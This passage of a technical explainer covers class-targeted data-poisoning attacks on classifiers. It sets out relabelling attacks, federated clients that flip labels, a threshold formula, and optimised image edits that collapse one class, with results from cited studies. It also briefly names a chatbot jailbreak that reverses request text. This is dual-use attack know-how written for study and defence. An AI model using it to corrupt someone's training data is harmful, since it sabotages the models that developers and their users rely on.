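# Class-targeted poisoning attacks: how corrupted training data lowers accuracy on one class, and how the damage is measured

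## What it means to poison one class

A class-targeted poisoning attack corrupts a classifier's training data so that the trained classifier fails on one class of inputs but still works on the others. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs of vehicles into cars, buses and trucks. In the simplest attack, the attacker relabels training photographs of trucks as "car", without altering the photographs or needing access to the program. A model trained on enough of these relabelled photographs will classify trucks as cars but still recognise most cars and buses. Trucks are then the *victim class*, whose accuracy the attacker wants to lower, and cars are the *destination class*, whose label the trucks receive.

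The US standards agency, NIST (2025), dates the first known case of poisoning of any kind to 2006, in a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms.

### Labels, and the people who can change them

A classifier of this sort learns from pairs, each an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$. For any input the model computes a score for every class, and its parameters $\theta$ (in a neural network, often millions of numbers) determine those scores. Training searches for parameters that make the total loss small:

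$$\min_\theta \sum_i \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

The loss $\ell$ is large when the model gives a low score to the recorded label. It doesn't depend on whether that label is true, so training on a truck labeled "car" adjusts the parameters to raise the "car" score for that image, just as training on a real car does. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a survey by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), cites experiments in which deep networks fitted random labels with zero training error but failed on new data.

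Labelling data is slow and expensive, as *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), another survey, points out, so few organisations label all their own. The rest collect data from outside sources or hand all of the training to a contractor. A dishonest contractor can change anything, as long as the finished model passes the customer's accuracy check. In other arrangements, an outsider controls only the labels. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) names crowd-sourced annotation, in which many scattered workers label the data, and knowledge distillation, in which another model's outputs serve as the labels. Poisoned data can also come from a data vendor or an insider with write access to the dataset.

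It is less clear how often class-targeted poisoning happens in practice. NIST considers poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world, because the attacker needs some control over training, and lists only a few documented cases. The case closest to a class-targeted attack involved VirusTotal, a service that classifies malware. Without changing labels directly, attackers submitted many similar samples of a single ransomware family, and the service misclassified that family.

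Labels are easier to corrupt in federated learning, where many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train one shared model without handing over their data, because the server never sees the labels. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme*, describe a round of federated learning in three stages. The server sends the current model to the clients. Each client trains the model on its private data and sends back an update, which is the resulting change in the parameters. The server then averages the updates and applies the average to the shared model.

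A client controlled by an attacker can relabel its own examples and otherwise follow the protocol. *GShield* (2025) describes a version in which the malicious client relabels all its victim-class examples as the destination class and trains for the usual number of passes. After several rounds, the shared model begins to misclassify victim-class examples as the destination class. The attacker in this version does not control the server or the honest clients.

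Two quantities describe how much data the attacker has corrupted, and they can differ by a factor of ten or more. The *flipped share* is the fraction of the victim class's training examples that carry the false label. The *poisoning rate* is the corrupted fraction of the whole training set. In one experiment, Li and colleagues gave the attacker 5 of 20 clients and had those clients relabel the handwritten digit 5 as 8. They picked 5 because it was already the weakest class, with around 60% accuracy before any attack, and the model often mistook it for an 8. When every client holds an even mix of digits, the flipped share is 25%, but the poisoning rate is between 2% and 3% because 5s make up only about a tenth of the digits.

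The rarer the victim class, the larger the share of it that a given poisoning rate can corrupt. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) reports an attack that relabelled trucks as cars. Its smallest dose was 48 labels, a poisoning rate of 0.5%, which implies a training set of about 9,600 examples. Trucks were about 3% of the set, or some 290, so the attacker had relabelled roughly one truck in six.

### Accuracy, recall and the confusion matrix

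To measure an attack's effect, an evaluator runs the trained model on test examples with trustworthy labels and counts its predictions in a *confusion matrix*, which has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. The matrix below is for a hypothetical model whose training data included relabelled trucks. The test set has 100 photographs of each class.

| True class | Predicted car | Predicted bus | Predicted truck | Recall |
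|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 95 | 3 | 2 | 95% |
| Bus | 4 | 94 | 2 | 94% |
| Truck | 60 | 3 | 37 | 37% |

*Overall accuracy* is the fraction of all test examples that the model classifies correctly: here (95 + 94 + 37) / 300, or about 75%. The *recall* of a class is the same fraction within one row, so the recall of trucks is 37%. Many papers call it per-class accuracy. The two measures are tied together, since overall accuracy is the average of the recalls, weighted by each class's share of the test set:

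$$\text{overall accuracy} = \sum_c w_c R_c$$

where $w_c$ is the share of class $c$ and $R_c$ its recall.

The matrix also shows that 60 of the 63 misclassified trucks were classified as cars, as one would expect if the attacker chose cars as the destination. Damage to the destination class can show up in its column but not in its row. Car recall is 95%, but only 95 of the model's 159 "car" predictions were correct, so a user who relies on that prediction will be wrong about two times in five.

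In real experiments, the destination class's recall can fall too. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) reports recall for each class across several pairs of victim and destination classes. The victim class's recall fell by more than 6% in most pairs, and the destination class's recall also changed substantially. The effect on the remaining classes was an order of magnitude smaller. An attack on one class therefore often affects two in practice, so a useful measure of *collateral damage*, the accuracy lost on examples outside the victim class, has to include the destination class.

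### Sorting attacks by their goal

An evaluator can choose among these measures based on the attacker's goal. If the attacker wants to make the model useless for everybody, the damage will show up in overall accuracy. If the attacker wants one class to fail, the evaluator needs the recall of each class. Neither measure helps much if the attacker wants the model to misread a single input, such as one particular photograph. The last goal is to plant a *backdoor*, which is behaviour learned in training that appears only when an input carries a *trigger*, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, while the model otherwise behaves normally.

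Zhao and colleagues have a category for each of these under what they call an attack's scope. The categories in NIST's March 2025 taxonomy match them less closely.

| What should fail | Scope in Zhao and colleagues | Category in NIST's March 2025 taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Broad-scope attack | Availability poisoning |
| One class | Single-class attack | None of its own; nearest is subpopulation poisoning, under targeted poisoning |
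| One input | Single-instance attack | Targeted poisoning |
| Inputs with a trigger | Single-pattern attack | Backdoor poisoning |

The "single-class attacks" in the survey by Zhao and colleagues are class-targeted attacks as defined above, because they disrupt every instance of one class and preserve performance on the others. The survey gives the category only a short paragraph, and the category's boundaries are unclear. One of the three works cited there is an attack by Alberti and colleagues that alters a single pixel per image, which the survey elsewhere describes as a backdoor.

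In NIST's taxonomy, the closest category to class-targeted poisoning is subpopulation poisoning, which degrades the model on a whole group of inputs. The attacker defines the group by shared features or by clusters in the model's internal representation. A class is also a group of inputs, but its label defines it, which makes it much easier to attack and audit. Under supply-chain attacks, NIST also describes the Dropout Attack, which lowers accuracy, precision or recall on chosen classes by manipulating the randomness in training, without poisoning any data.

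On 9 November 2026, NIST published a draft successor to this taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2026), which builds on the earlier series and is open for comment until 18 December. According to NIST's announcement (2026), the draft concentrates on attacks on agentic systems, which are AI systems that act on a user's behalf. Its categories could change before the final version, so the March 2025 edition remains the settled one.

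*Wild Patterns Reloaded* instead describes an attack's goal by separate properties. An attack can target a specific set of samples or any sample, and it can aim to cause one particular wrong answer or any wrong answer. Relabelling trucks as cars is specific in both respects. The survey also classifies attacks by the kind of security they violate, but the one-class case is hard to place. An integrity attack leaves normal operation intact, while an availability attack denies service to legitimate users. Most users of the vehicle classifier would notice nothing, which suggests an integrity violation, but a haulage firm that photographs only trucks would lose the service altogether, which suggests an availability violation.

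### Two meanings of "target class"

Papers on these attacks use the term "target class" differently. In much of the federated-learning literature, the "source class" is the victim and the "target class" is the destination. Papers that follow this usage include *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2022), *GShield* and *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, however, the target class is the rare class under attack, trucks. *AntiFLipper* (2025), which proposes a defence, refers more loosely to accuracy on the classes that the attack targets.

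Li and colleagues use "target class" in both senses in the same paper. In their introduction, the attacker flips labels "to the target class", so the term means the destination of the flipped labels, but in their threat model it means the victim, the class whose accuracy the attacker wants to lower.

A 40-point drop in accuracy on the "target class" is what the attacker wanted if the term means the class to be misclassified, but collateral damage if it means the class the attacker wants those examples mistaken for. Calling the first the "victim class" and the second the "destination class" avoids this ambiguity.

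"Class-targeted" has a second meaning. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, use it for a method that alters the images but not their labels. They use a fixed permutation to assign each class a different target class. They then change each training image, so slightly that a person would barely notice, to shift an already trained network's prediction toward the target class. For example, an image of a hen gains faint features of an ostrich but keeps the label "hen".

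Because the permutation moves every class, the attack lowers accuracy on every class. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, the accuracy of a model trained on the altered images fell from 66.56% to 1.45%. A version that pushed images toward no particular class lowered it to 36.63%. "Targeted" here refers to the direction of the perturbation, and the attack is meant to ruin the whole model. The method can also serve a narrower purpose. In a face-recognition test, Fowl and colleagues altered only the images of the people they wanted to protect, and accuracy on those people dropped to 8%.

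### What "Flip attack" refers to

A flip attack relabels some training examples of a victim class $v$ as a destination class $d$, leaving the inputs and all other labels unchanged. *Poisoned Acoustics* calls this a "targeted label flip". "Flip attack" is a descriptive name, and no paper appears to use it as the proper name of an attack that suppresses one class, with its own definition and metric.

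The older term, "label flipping", is too broad to refer only to attacks on one class. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* applies it to any poisoning that changes only labels, and Zhao and colleagues' formula for problems with more than two classes replaces a label with a random wrong one. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) distinguishes random flipping, which lowers accuracy on all classes, from specific flipping, which targets one.

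*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports an attack that degraded a classifier broadly. The experiment flipped up to 20% of the labels in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on the result. Accuracy fell by 7.05 percentage points, and macro-F1, a score that gives each class equal weight, fell by 7.16. Each digit makes up roughly a tenth of the test set, so if the whole drop in accuracy had come from one class, that class's recall would have had to fall by about 70 points.

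Attacks on one class are harder to distinguish from attacks on overall accuracy when there are only two classes. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) studies models that read labelled table rows as context when they make a prediction. Its label-flipping attack relabels malicious rows as benign without changing their features. The procedure is a Flip attack with "malicious" as the victim class, but the stated objective is broad degradation, and the paper measures accuracy on the whole clean test set. Recall on the malicious class is needed to tell whether the model misses malicious rows in particular, because overall accuracy combines errors on both classes.

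The Flip attack is different from several techniques with similar names. FLIP, the method in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023), plants a backdoor by changing only labels, while *FLIP* (2022) is a defence against backdoors in federated learning. In sign flipping, a federated client reverses the direction of its model update. A bit flip alters a stored parameter in memory. FlipAttack is a jailbreak that disguises a forbidden request to a chatbot by reversing its text.

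## How relabelling one class makes a model lose it

A Flip attacker relabels some of the truck photographs in the training data as cars, and training then runs as usual. The finished model misclassifies many trucks, even in ordinary new photographs that the attacker has never seen.

Tolpegin and colleagues point out in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* that a non-expert can carry out a relabelling attack, because it requires no change to the training software and no knowledge of the model's architecture, its loss function or other people's data. Gupta, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need*, define a version that relabels several victim classes as a single destination class. All the victim classes lose accuracy, and the destination class gains some.

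### How a wrong label moves the model

The last layer of a neural network classifier usually takes a list of features $h$, computed from the input by the earlier layers, and turns it into a probability for each class. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, write out how training changes this layer. A training example with label $y$ moves the weights of class $c$ in proportion to

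$$(\mathbf{1}[y=c] - p_c)\,h$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the model currently gives to class $c$, and $\mathbf{1}[y=c]$ is 1 if $c$ is the recorded label and 0 otherwise. Each example pulls the weights of its labelled class toward its own features and pushes the weights of the other classes away. The more the model disagrees with a label, the harder that example pulls.

Suppose a partly trained model gives a truck photograph a 90% probability of being a truck. With the label "truck", the photograph pulls on the truck weights with a strength of 0.1. With the label "car", it pushes them away with a strength of 0.9, so one relabelled truck cancels nine honest ones. The imbalance shrinks as the model becomes less sure about trucks. If all trucks looked exactly alike and the attacker had relabelled a share $q$ of them, the two forces would balance at the truck probability $p$ where

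$$(1-q)(1-p) = q\,p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p = 1-q$$

With a quarter of the trucks relabelled, the model would learn to assign "truck" a 75% probability. Its confidence would be lower than before, but its answer would still be right.

### A threshold for each input

Real trucks don't look alike, and some of them look a lot like cars. The threshold below is an original calculation rather than a published result, although its main ingredient appears in Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*. For a given input, let $p_v$ and $p_d$ be the probabilities, in clean data, that it belongs to the victim class and to the destination class. If the attacker relabels a random share $q$ of the victim class, the probabilities in the poisoned data become

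$$p_v' = (1-q)\,p_v, \qquad p_d' = p_d + q\,p_v$$

The best prediction is the class with the highest probability. For an input that used to belong most probably to the victim class, the destination class overtakes it when $p_d' > p_v'$, which means

$$q > \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{p_d}{p_v}\right)$$

The model's prediction for a clear-cut truck, with $p_d$ close to zero, changes to "car" only when the attacker has relabelled more than half of the trucks. For a boxy, van-like truck with $p_v = 0.6$ and $p_d = 0.3$, relabelling more than one quarter is enough, because at exactly one quarter both classes have a probability of 0.45. When the relabelled fraction is below an input's threshold, the model still classifies that input correctly, but with less confidence.

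Different inputs in a class therefore become misclassified at different flipped shares. At a flipped share $q$, the model misclassifies the inputs for which $p_d/p_v$ exceeds $1-2q$, so recall falls gradually if the class contains many ambiguous examples and abruptly, near $q = 1/2$, if it contains few.

The formula also predicts the effect on other classes. The destination class's probability only goes up, so cars that the clean model mistook for trucks should now be classified correctly, and car recall should rise. The prediction for an input from a third class, such as a bus, changes only if the input already looked a lot like a truck.

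The attack is also easier when the victim class is rare and the destination class is common, because $p_v$ and $p_d$ depend on how common each class is. For a photograph whose features are four times as typical of trucks as of cars, $p_d/p_v$ is 0.25 and the threshold is 37.5% if the two classes are equally common. If cars are twice as common as trucks, the ratio doubles and the threshold falls to 25%.

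Sending all the wrong labels to one class is also much more damaging than spreading them out. Oyen and colleagues show that if wrong labels fall evenly on all the other classes, the best prediction stays the same until the corrupted fraction reaches $(c-1)/c$ for $c$ classes, or 90% for ten classes. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) gives the same limit. If the wrong labels all go to one class, the limit can be as low as 50%, however many classes there are. Both limits are cases of a general result in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024), which proves that a classifier that is optimal for the clean data stays optimal for the noisy data as long as the noise doesn't change any input's most probable class.

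Oyen and colleagues tested the 50% limit on a network with two hidden layers, using synthetic points in up to ten classes. When every class lost labels to one specific wrong class, accuracy held up until about half the labels were wrong, then dropped steeply. When the wrong labels were concentrated on examples far from the true boundary between classes, accuracy fell with only 10% or 20% of labels wrong. In that case, $q$ in the formula stands for the share of wrong labels near an input. An attacker who relabels only pickup trucks could push that share above one half for pickups while relabelling a small part of the whole class.

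### What the threshold leaves out

The calculation assumes a model that learns the probabilities in its training data exactly and nothing else. Real networks can also memorise individual examples. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained a small network on handwritten digits after giving 40% of them random wrong labels. Around the fifth pass through the data, the network still predicted the true digit for about 96% of the mislabelled examples, and its accuracy on clean test digits peaked at 96.5%. By pass 200, it had memorised 98% of the wrong labels, and test accuracy had dropped to 65.9%.

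A 40% noise rate spread over nine wrong digits is far below the 90% limit, so the best prediction for any clear digit hadn't changed, and memorisation alone lowered accuracy. Final accuracy in these runs was close to the fraction of correct labels: 85.5% with 20% of labels wrong, 65.9% with 40% and 43.0% with 60%. A network that memorises a Flip attack in the same way would lose recall roughly in proportion to the share of labels flipped, with no threshold.

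Baygorrea and Gomes also tried noise much closer to a Flip attack, in which every digit lost labels to the next digit up. With 40% of labels changed, the network gave 21% of the mislabelled examples their wrong label after a single pass through the training data. It had learned as a general rule that some 3s are 4s, rather than memorising the changed labels, because it made the same mistake on 19% of comparable examples whether or not their labels had been changed. This early effect was about 1% with 10% or 20% of labels changed, and about 4% with 30% changed. The formula predicts such a steep rise somewhat before one half for a network that is still unsure about many digits.

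Networks don't always learn true labels before wrong ones. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that models fitted the wrong labels first on arithmetic tasks, and on handwritten digits with a three-layer network, when every training step used the whole dataset. In these cases, wrong labels produced a stronger training signal per example than correct ones. These results suggest that stopping training early, a common precaution against wrong labels, won't always help.

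Regularisation, a set of techniques that keep a model simple, could raise or lower the threshold. A simple model may ignore a few contradictory labels, but it has less freedom to treat clear and ambiguous trucks differently. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* reports that mislabelling 5% of a digit dataset, without targeting one class, lowered the accuracy of two linear models by 2.4 to 2.8 points. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, lost about half a point.

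In *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection*, Ajmal, Halunen and colleagues (2026) tested an extremely simple model, a quantum classifier with 24 adjustable parameters. They trained it to separate network attacks from benign traffic, with some of the attacks relabelled as benign. At flipped shares of 5% and 10%, the model still caught all 284 attacks in the test set. At 15%, it missed 38.7% of them. False alarms on benign traffic fell from 11.1% to 2.8% between the lowest and highest shares, in line with the prediction that the destination class gains accuracy.

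According to the formula, relabelling 15% of attacks as benign should make the model misclassify only attacks that were already at least 70% as likely to be benign as malicious. Many may have been that ambiguous, since the classifier received only four features, compressed from 78. But all five training runs at 15% ended at nearly the same accuracy, which Ajmal and colleagues interpret as a switch to a different solution rather than a gradual decline. A model with 24 parameters can hardly start misclassifying the ambiguous attacks without also moving its boundary for clear ones.

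### Dogs labelled as cats: the founding federated experiment

Federated learning adds another complication, because the server averages models instead of pooling data. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2023) traces label flipping from centralised training to the federated setting, and credits Tolpegin and colleagues' experiments as one of the two early demonstrations in that setting.

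Tolpegin and colleagues used two ten-class image datasets, CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of animals and vehicles) and Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing). They divided the training images at random among 50 clients. In each of 200 rounds, the server picked 5 clients, each trained the model for one pass over its own images, and the server averaged the resulting models. Malicious clients relabelled all their victim-class images. Most results are averages over 10 runs.

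The data is divided among clients at random, so each client holds about the same number of dog images. The share of dog images that are relabelled therefore equals, on average, the share of clients that are malicious. The table shows the results of relabelling dogs as cats.

| Malicious clients | Loss in dog recall (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0 |
| 4% | 3.2 |
| 10% | 7.9 |
| 20% | 25.4 |
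| 30% | 49.5 |
| 40% | 69.2 |

The last figure means that recall for the class fell to zero. The loss also grew faster than the share of flipped labels. Tripling the share from 10% to 30% multiplied the loss by six, which doesn't fit a model that only memorises wrong labels in proportion to their number.

#### Side effects on the other classes

In the comparison of side effects, with 10% of clients malicious, dog recall fell by 6.1 points and cat recall rose by 3.0, while the changes in the other eight classes totalled 0.17 points. Recall for the destination class rose in all six pairs, by 0.25 to 3.0 points, as the formula predicts.

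The gain seems to have been far larger in the strongest attack. Dogs are a tenth of the test set, so losing 69 points of dog recall should by itself lower overall accuracy by about 6.9 points. Overall accuracy fell by only 3.9 points, from 78.3% to 74.4%, so the other classes must have gained about 30 points of recall combined. Most of that gain probably came from cats that the clean model had misclassified as dogs.

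#### Which pairs are easiest to attack

Similar classes are probably the easiest to confuse, and some attackers choose the wrong label on that basis. Xie and colleagues describe a "semi-targeted" attack in which a malicious client runs its own images through the shared model, averages the features of each class, and picks the class whose average is closest to the victim's. If clients hold different mixes of classes, the attacker instead tries each wrong label on its examples of the victim class and picks the one that produces the smallest gradient, meaning the one that requires the least change to the model.

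Tolpegin and colleagues found no simple relationship between how often a clean model confused two classes and how much recall the relabelled class lost. The clean model mistook dogs for cats 200 times in 1,000 test images and airplanes for birds only 16 times. Yet with 30% malicious clients, airplanes lost 48.3 points of recall, almost as much as dogs, and with 40% they lost 73 points, more than dogs. They concluded that an attacker may find it hard to identify the most vulnerable pair of classes.

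Part of this comes from measuring the loss in points, because recall for airplanes was higher to begin with and could fall further. The table compares each class's loss at 30% malicious clients with that class's recall in runs whose last round had no malicious clients.

| Victim and destination | Mistakes by the clean model, per 1,000 | Recall lost (points) | Approximate share of recall lost |
|---|---|---|---|
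| Dog → cat | 200 | 49.5 | 68% |
| Car → truck | 56 | 36.3 | 41% |
| Airplane → bird | 16 | 48.3 | 59% |
| Shirt → T-shirt | 118 | 19.9 | 27% |
| Coat → shirt | 51 | 28.7 | 32% |
| Trousers → dress | 18 | 40.3 | 42% |

Counts of the clean model's mistakes are a poor guide to which class will fail. Dogs now rank first among the photographs, as expected if similarity helps the attacker, but airplanes still lost more accuracy than cars. Among the clothes, the order is exactly reversed, and trousers, which the clean model hardly ever mistook for dresses, lost the most.

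#### Early and late attacks

Whether the damage lasted depended largely on when malicious clients took part. When they took part only before round 75, the victim class's recall dropped during the attack and recovered soon after it ended. The final models were about as good as unpoisoned ones, although a few CIFAR-10 runs needed another 50 to 100 rounds to recover. When they took part only from round 75 onwards, the damage could persist to the end of training, and victim recall in one CIFAR-10 example finished about 10 points lower.

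Even damage done late in training faded unless malicious clients kept taking part. Tolpegin and colleagues compared final models according to whether the last round included a malicious client. Dog recall was 57.5% if it did and 73.1% if it didn't. For coats relabelled as shirts, the figures were 51.5% and 89.6%. When a round had three or four more malicious clients than the round before, recall on the relabelled class could immediately fall by 40 to 60 percentage points, and it could recover by as much when they left.

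When 5 of 50 clients are malicious, a random draw of five includes at least one malicious client about 42% of the time. The modest average losses at 10% therefore combine many runs that end with little damage and some that end with much more. An attacker can raise the chance that malicious devices are drawn by keeping them online when honest ones are not. If the system uses only phones that are charging, for example, the attacker can do this during the day. In simulations where malicious clients made up at least 10% of all clients and were much more likely to be available than honest ones, the loss in recall could exceed 20 points.

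### Circles labelled as donuts: when the share of clients misleads

In those experiments, the share of malicious clients and the share of flipped labels were always about equal, so the results can't show which one matters. Perifanis and Pavlidis separated the two by giving ten clients very uneven data. The task was to recognise sketches from Quick, Draw!, an online drawing game, and malicious clients relabelled all their circles as donuts.

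The model also started from a different point, having already learned the ten classes in centralised training, to an accuracy of about 97.6%. The federated stage lasted 50 rounds, included all ten clients in every round and adjusted only the model's last layer, which holds about 1% of its parameters.

| Malicious clients | Share of all circles relabelled | Test circles classified as donuts |
|---|---|---|
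| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0.6% |
| 1 of 10 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 5 of 10 | 21.4% | 0.6% |
| 3 of 10 | 64.3% | 12.6% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 97.8% |

An attack by half the clients had no effect, because those clients held only 296 of the 1,381 training circles. A different group of three clients held 888 and did some damage. The damage depended on how much of the victim class the attackers controlled. A defender who knows that 30% of clients are malicious can't tell whether a class is in danger without knowing who holds its examples.

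Perifanis and Pavlidis explain the result with much the same reasoning that underlies the threshold formula. Averaging approximately minimises the loss on everyone's data combined, and predicting "donut" for circles gives the lower loss only when most of the combined circles carry that label. Their evidence for a threshold at one half is weak, though. They ran each setting once and tested nothing between 21.4% and 64.3%, so the turning point could lie anywhere in that range.

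### Checking the formula against both experiments

The formula correctly predicts the general shape of the results in both cases. Dogs and cats overlap, and dog recall declined steadily as the share of flipped labels rose. The sketches were nearly all clear-cut, and relabelling a fifth of the circles changed nothing. The table compares the formula's predictions with the results.

| Flipped share | Inputs that should change | Dogs as cats, in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* | Circles as donuts, in Perifanis and Pavlidis |
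|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $p_d/p_v$ above 0.80 | 7.9 points lost | not tested |
| 20% to 21.4% | above 0.60 to 0.57 | 25.4 points lost | no effect |
| 30% | above 0.40 | 49.5 points lost | not tested |
| 40% | above 0.20 | all recall lost | not tested |
| 64.3% | all | not tested | 12.6% misclassified |
| 100% | all | not tested | 97.8% misclassified |

The measured results fit the formula less well. With 40% of dogs relabelled, the model should still have recognised any dog image that was less than a fifth as likely to be a cat as a dog. Surely some dogs are that distinctive, but the model recognised none. The result for trousers is harder to explain with the formula. Trousers hardly resemble dresses, yet their recall fell by about two-fifths when 30% of clients were malicious.

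The undefended runs in *AntiFLipper* show the same excess more cleanly. Malicious clients swapped labels in both directions within each pair of classes, so that 0s became 1s and 1s became 0s. With a two-way swap, the difference between the two probabilities shrinks to $(1-2q)(p_v - p_d)$, which changes sign only at $q = 1/2$, so at 40% no input's predicted class should change, however ambiguous the input is. Yet when 40% of clients swapped all their labels, accuracy fell to about 50% on handwritten digits and to between 42% and 44% on CIFAR-10. All clients took part in every round, so an unlucky draw of clients can't explain the drop.

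Averaging probably explains why the formula fails here. Perifanis and Pavlidis show that if each client takes just one plain training step, averaging the clients' results is the same as taking one step on their pooled data, so the formula should apply. But clients in all these experiments trained for at least one full pass before the server averaged anything. An honest client starts each round from a model that already predicts most of its labels, so its training changes the model little. The same model gets a malicious client's false labels wrong, and training on them can move it a long way in the opposite direction. A minority of malicious clients could then outweigh the honest majority in the average. None of these papers isolates this effect, so the explanation is plausible but has not been measured.

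Another result in *AntiFLipper* is consistent with it. When the same 40% of clients changed only half or a quarter of their labels, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 71.9% and 73.6% respectively, close to the 74.3% reached when only 10% of clients attacked. Those clients still had many correct labels, which could limit how far the wrong ones shifted their models. But the overall share of wrong labels was also lower, at about 20% and 10%, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

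For the circles, the formula predicts too much damage. With 64.3% of them relabelled, the model should have classified every test circle as a donut, but it did so for only about one in eight. The attack may have needed more time, since its success rate was still rising slowly when training stopped at round 50. The model had also already learned to recognise circles well before the attack began. Perifanis and Pavlidis chose to give the clients atypical sketches that were hard for the model to classify, so the false labels were mostly on odd-looking circles, while the test used ordinary ones. And although the three malicious clients held 64.3% of the circles, their weight in the average depended on their share of all the training data, which was only 34.3%.

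The formula is therefore most useful for comparing classes and for seeing why ambiguous examples fail first. A model can lose a class even when fewer than half of its examples are relabelled. The trousers and the swapped digits are examples, and the vehicle-sound study *Poisoned Acoustics* reports another, in which relabelling roughly one truck in six made a model classify 95.7% of trucks as cars.

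## Attacks that choose or craft the poison to spare the other classes

Relabelling one class can require very few false labels (48 in *Poisoned Acoustics*), but it can also have almost no effect or damage classes that the attacker wanted to spare. Zhao and Lao (2020) found both problems in *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*. They took a network that had already reached 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and retrained it on 1,000 images, half of them poisoned. Relabelling only the trucks in the poisoned half as airplanes lowered truck recall by 8 points. Relabelling every poisoned image as an airplane lowered truck recall by 18 points, but it also lowered deer recall by 33 and frog recall by 22.

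### The two-level problem

An attacker looking for the best possible poison has to solve one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem is ordinary training: given some poisoned data, the developer finds the parameters that minimise the loss. The outer problem is the attacker's: of all the poison they could add, which set leads to a trained model that errs where they want? For an attack on one class, one way to write this is

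$$\max_{D_p}\;\big[L_v(\theta^*)-\mu\,L_{\text{rest}}(\theta^*)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\sum_{(x,y)\in D\,\cup\,D_p}\ell(f_\theta(x),y)$$

Here $D$ is the clean data and $D_p$ is the poison. $L_v$ is the trained model's loss on correctly labelled examples of the victim class, $L_{\text{rest}}$ is its loss on all other classes, and $\mu$ is the weight the attacker gives to sparing those classes. In a Flip attack, the attacker guesses a good $D_p$ without solving an optimization problem.

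The problem is hard because testing even one candidate requires training a model on it. To improve a candidate step by step, the attacker would need to know how the trained parameters respond to a small change in one poisoned image, which takes a great deal of computation for a deep network. Attackers therefore use approximations. Influence functions estimate the response from the curvature of the loss around the unpoisoned model, while a cruder method treats all of training as a single step. Zhao and Lao state their attacks as two-level problems but, instead of solving them, use the network's class scores to decide how to edit each image.

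### Everything becomes one class, or one class fails

Zhao and Lao distinguish two goals. An *error-generic* attack ruins the whole model by making it classify nearly everything as one class. In their example, a military image classifier reports birds and planes as missiles. An *error-specific* attack is class-targeted. It makes the model fail on one class while staying accurate on the others, so the same classifier misses only the missiles.

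Both attacks exploit slight similarities between classes in a network's scores. A network that classifies an image as a frog usually also gives "deer" a small score. Zhao and Lao edit the frog image to raise its "frog" score and lower its "deer" score, then label it "deer". This makes the mismatch between image and label about as large as possible, so training has to move the boundary between the classes a long way to fit the image.

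In the error-generic attack, a single edited image can greatly reduce a network's accuracy. Retraining the CIFAR-10 network on one such image raised its test error from 20% to about 70% within 20 passes, while an ordinary relabelled image added only about 8 points after 50 passes. On ImageNet, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, fell from 74.87% to 6.73%. Retraining on one image is an extreme test because no correct data counteracts the poison, but the ordinary relabelled image was tested the same way and did much less damage.

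That approach can't work for the error-specific attack, because retraining on images from one class also shifts the model's predictions for the others. Zhao and Lao therefore include equal numbers of images from every class. They edit the victim-class images as above and give them the false label. The other images keep their true labels and are edited only to look more typical of their class to the network. These correctly labelled images keep the model's predictions for the other classes stable while the mislabelled ones change its predictions for the victim class.

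When trucks were the victim class and airplanes the destination, truck recall fell by 51 points, compared with 8 for plain flips. No other class lost more than 5.3 points. Airplane recall rose by 7 points, as the threshold formula predicts for a destination class. The poisoned half in the plain-flip comparison also contained correctly labelled images of the other classes, so the larger drop in truck recall must come from editing the images.

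How much the editing helps depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters.

| Learning rate | Truck recall lost, plain flips (points) | Truck recall lost, edited images (points) | Largest loss in another class, edited images (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 4.5 | 27.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.00001 | 8.0 | 51.1 | 5.3 |
| 0.00004 | 25.5 | 66.6 | 3.5 |
| 0.0001 | 41.3 | 65.9 | 3.3 |

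The finding that plain flips do little therefore applies only to retraining at a low learning rate. Zhao and Lao chose a rate close to the one at which the original training had ended. If the clean half of the 1,000 images was spread evenly over the ten classes, about half of all the trucks carried the false label, the share at which the threshold formula predicts a collapse. But at the low rate, the network apparently never came close to fitting the new labels and kept most of what it had learned in its original training.

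The attack also needs many edited images to work well. Truck recall fell by 7.9 points when 10% of the 1,000 images were poisoned, and by 4.9 points when the retraining set had 100 images and half were poisoned. On ImageNet, the victim class lost 62 points when 100 poisoned images were added to 1,000 clean ones, although Zhao and Lao found the other classes harder to protect there than on CIFAR-10. Their CIFAR-10 results for the error-specific attack all use the same pair, trucks and airplanes, so they don't show how much the choice of classes matters.

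### Groups within and across classes

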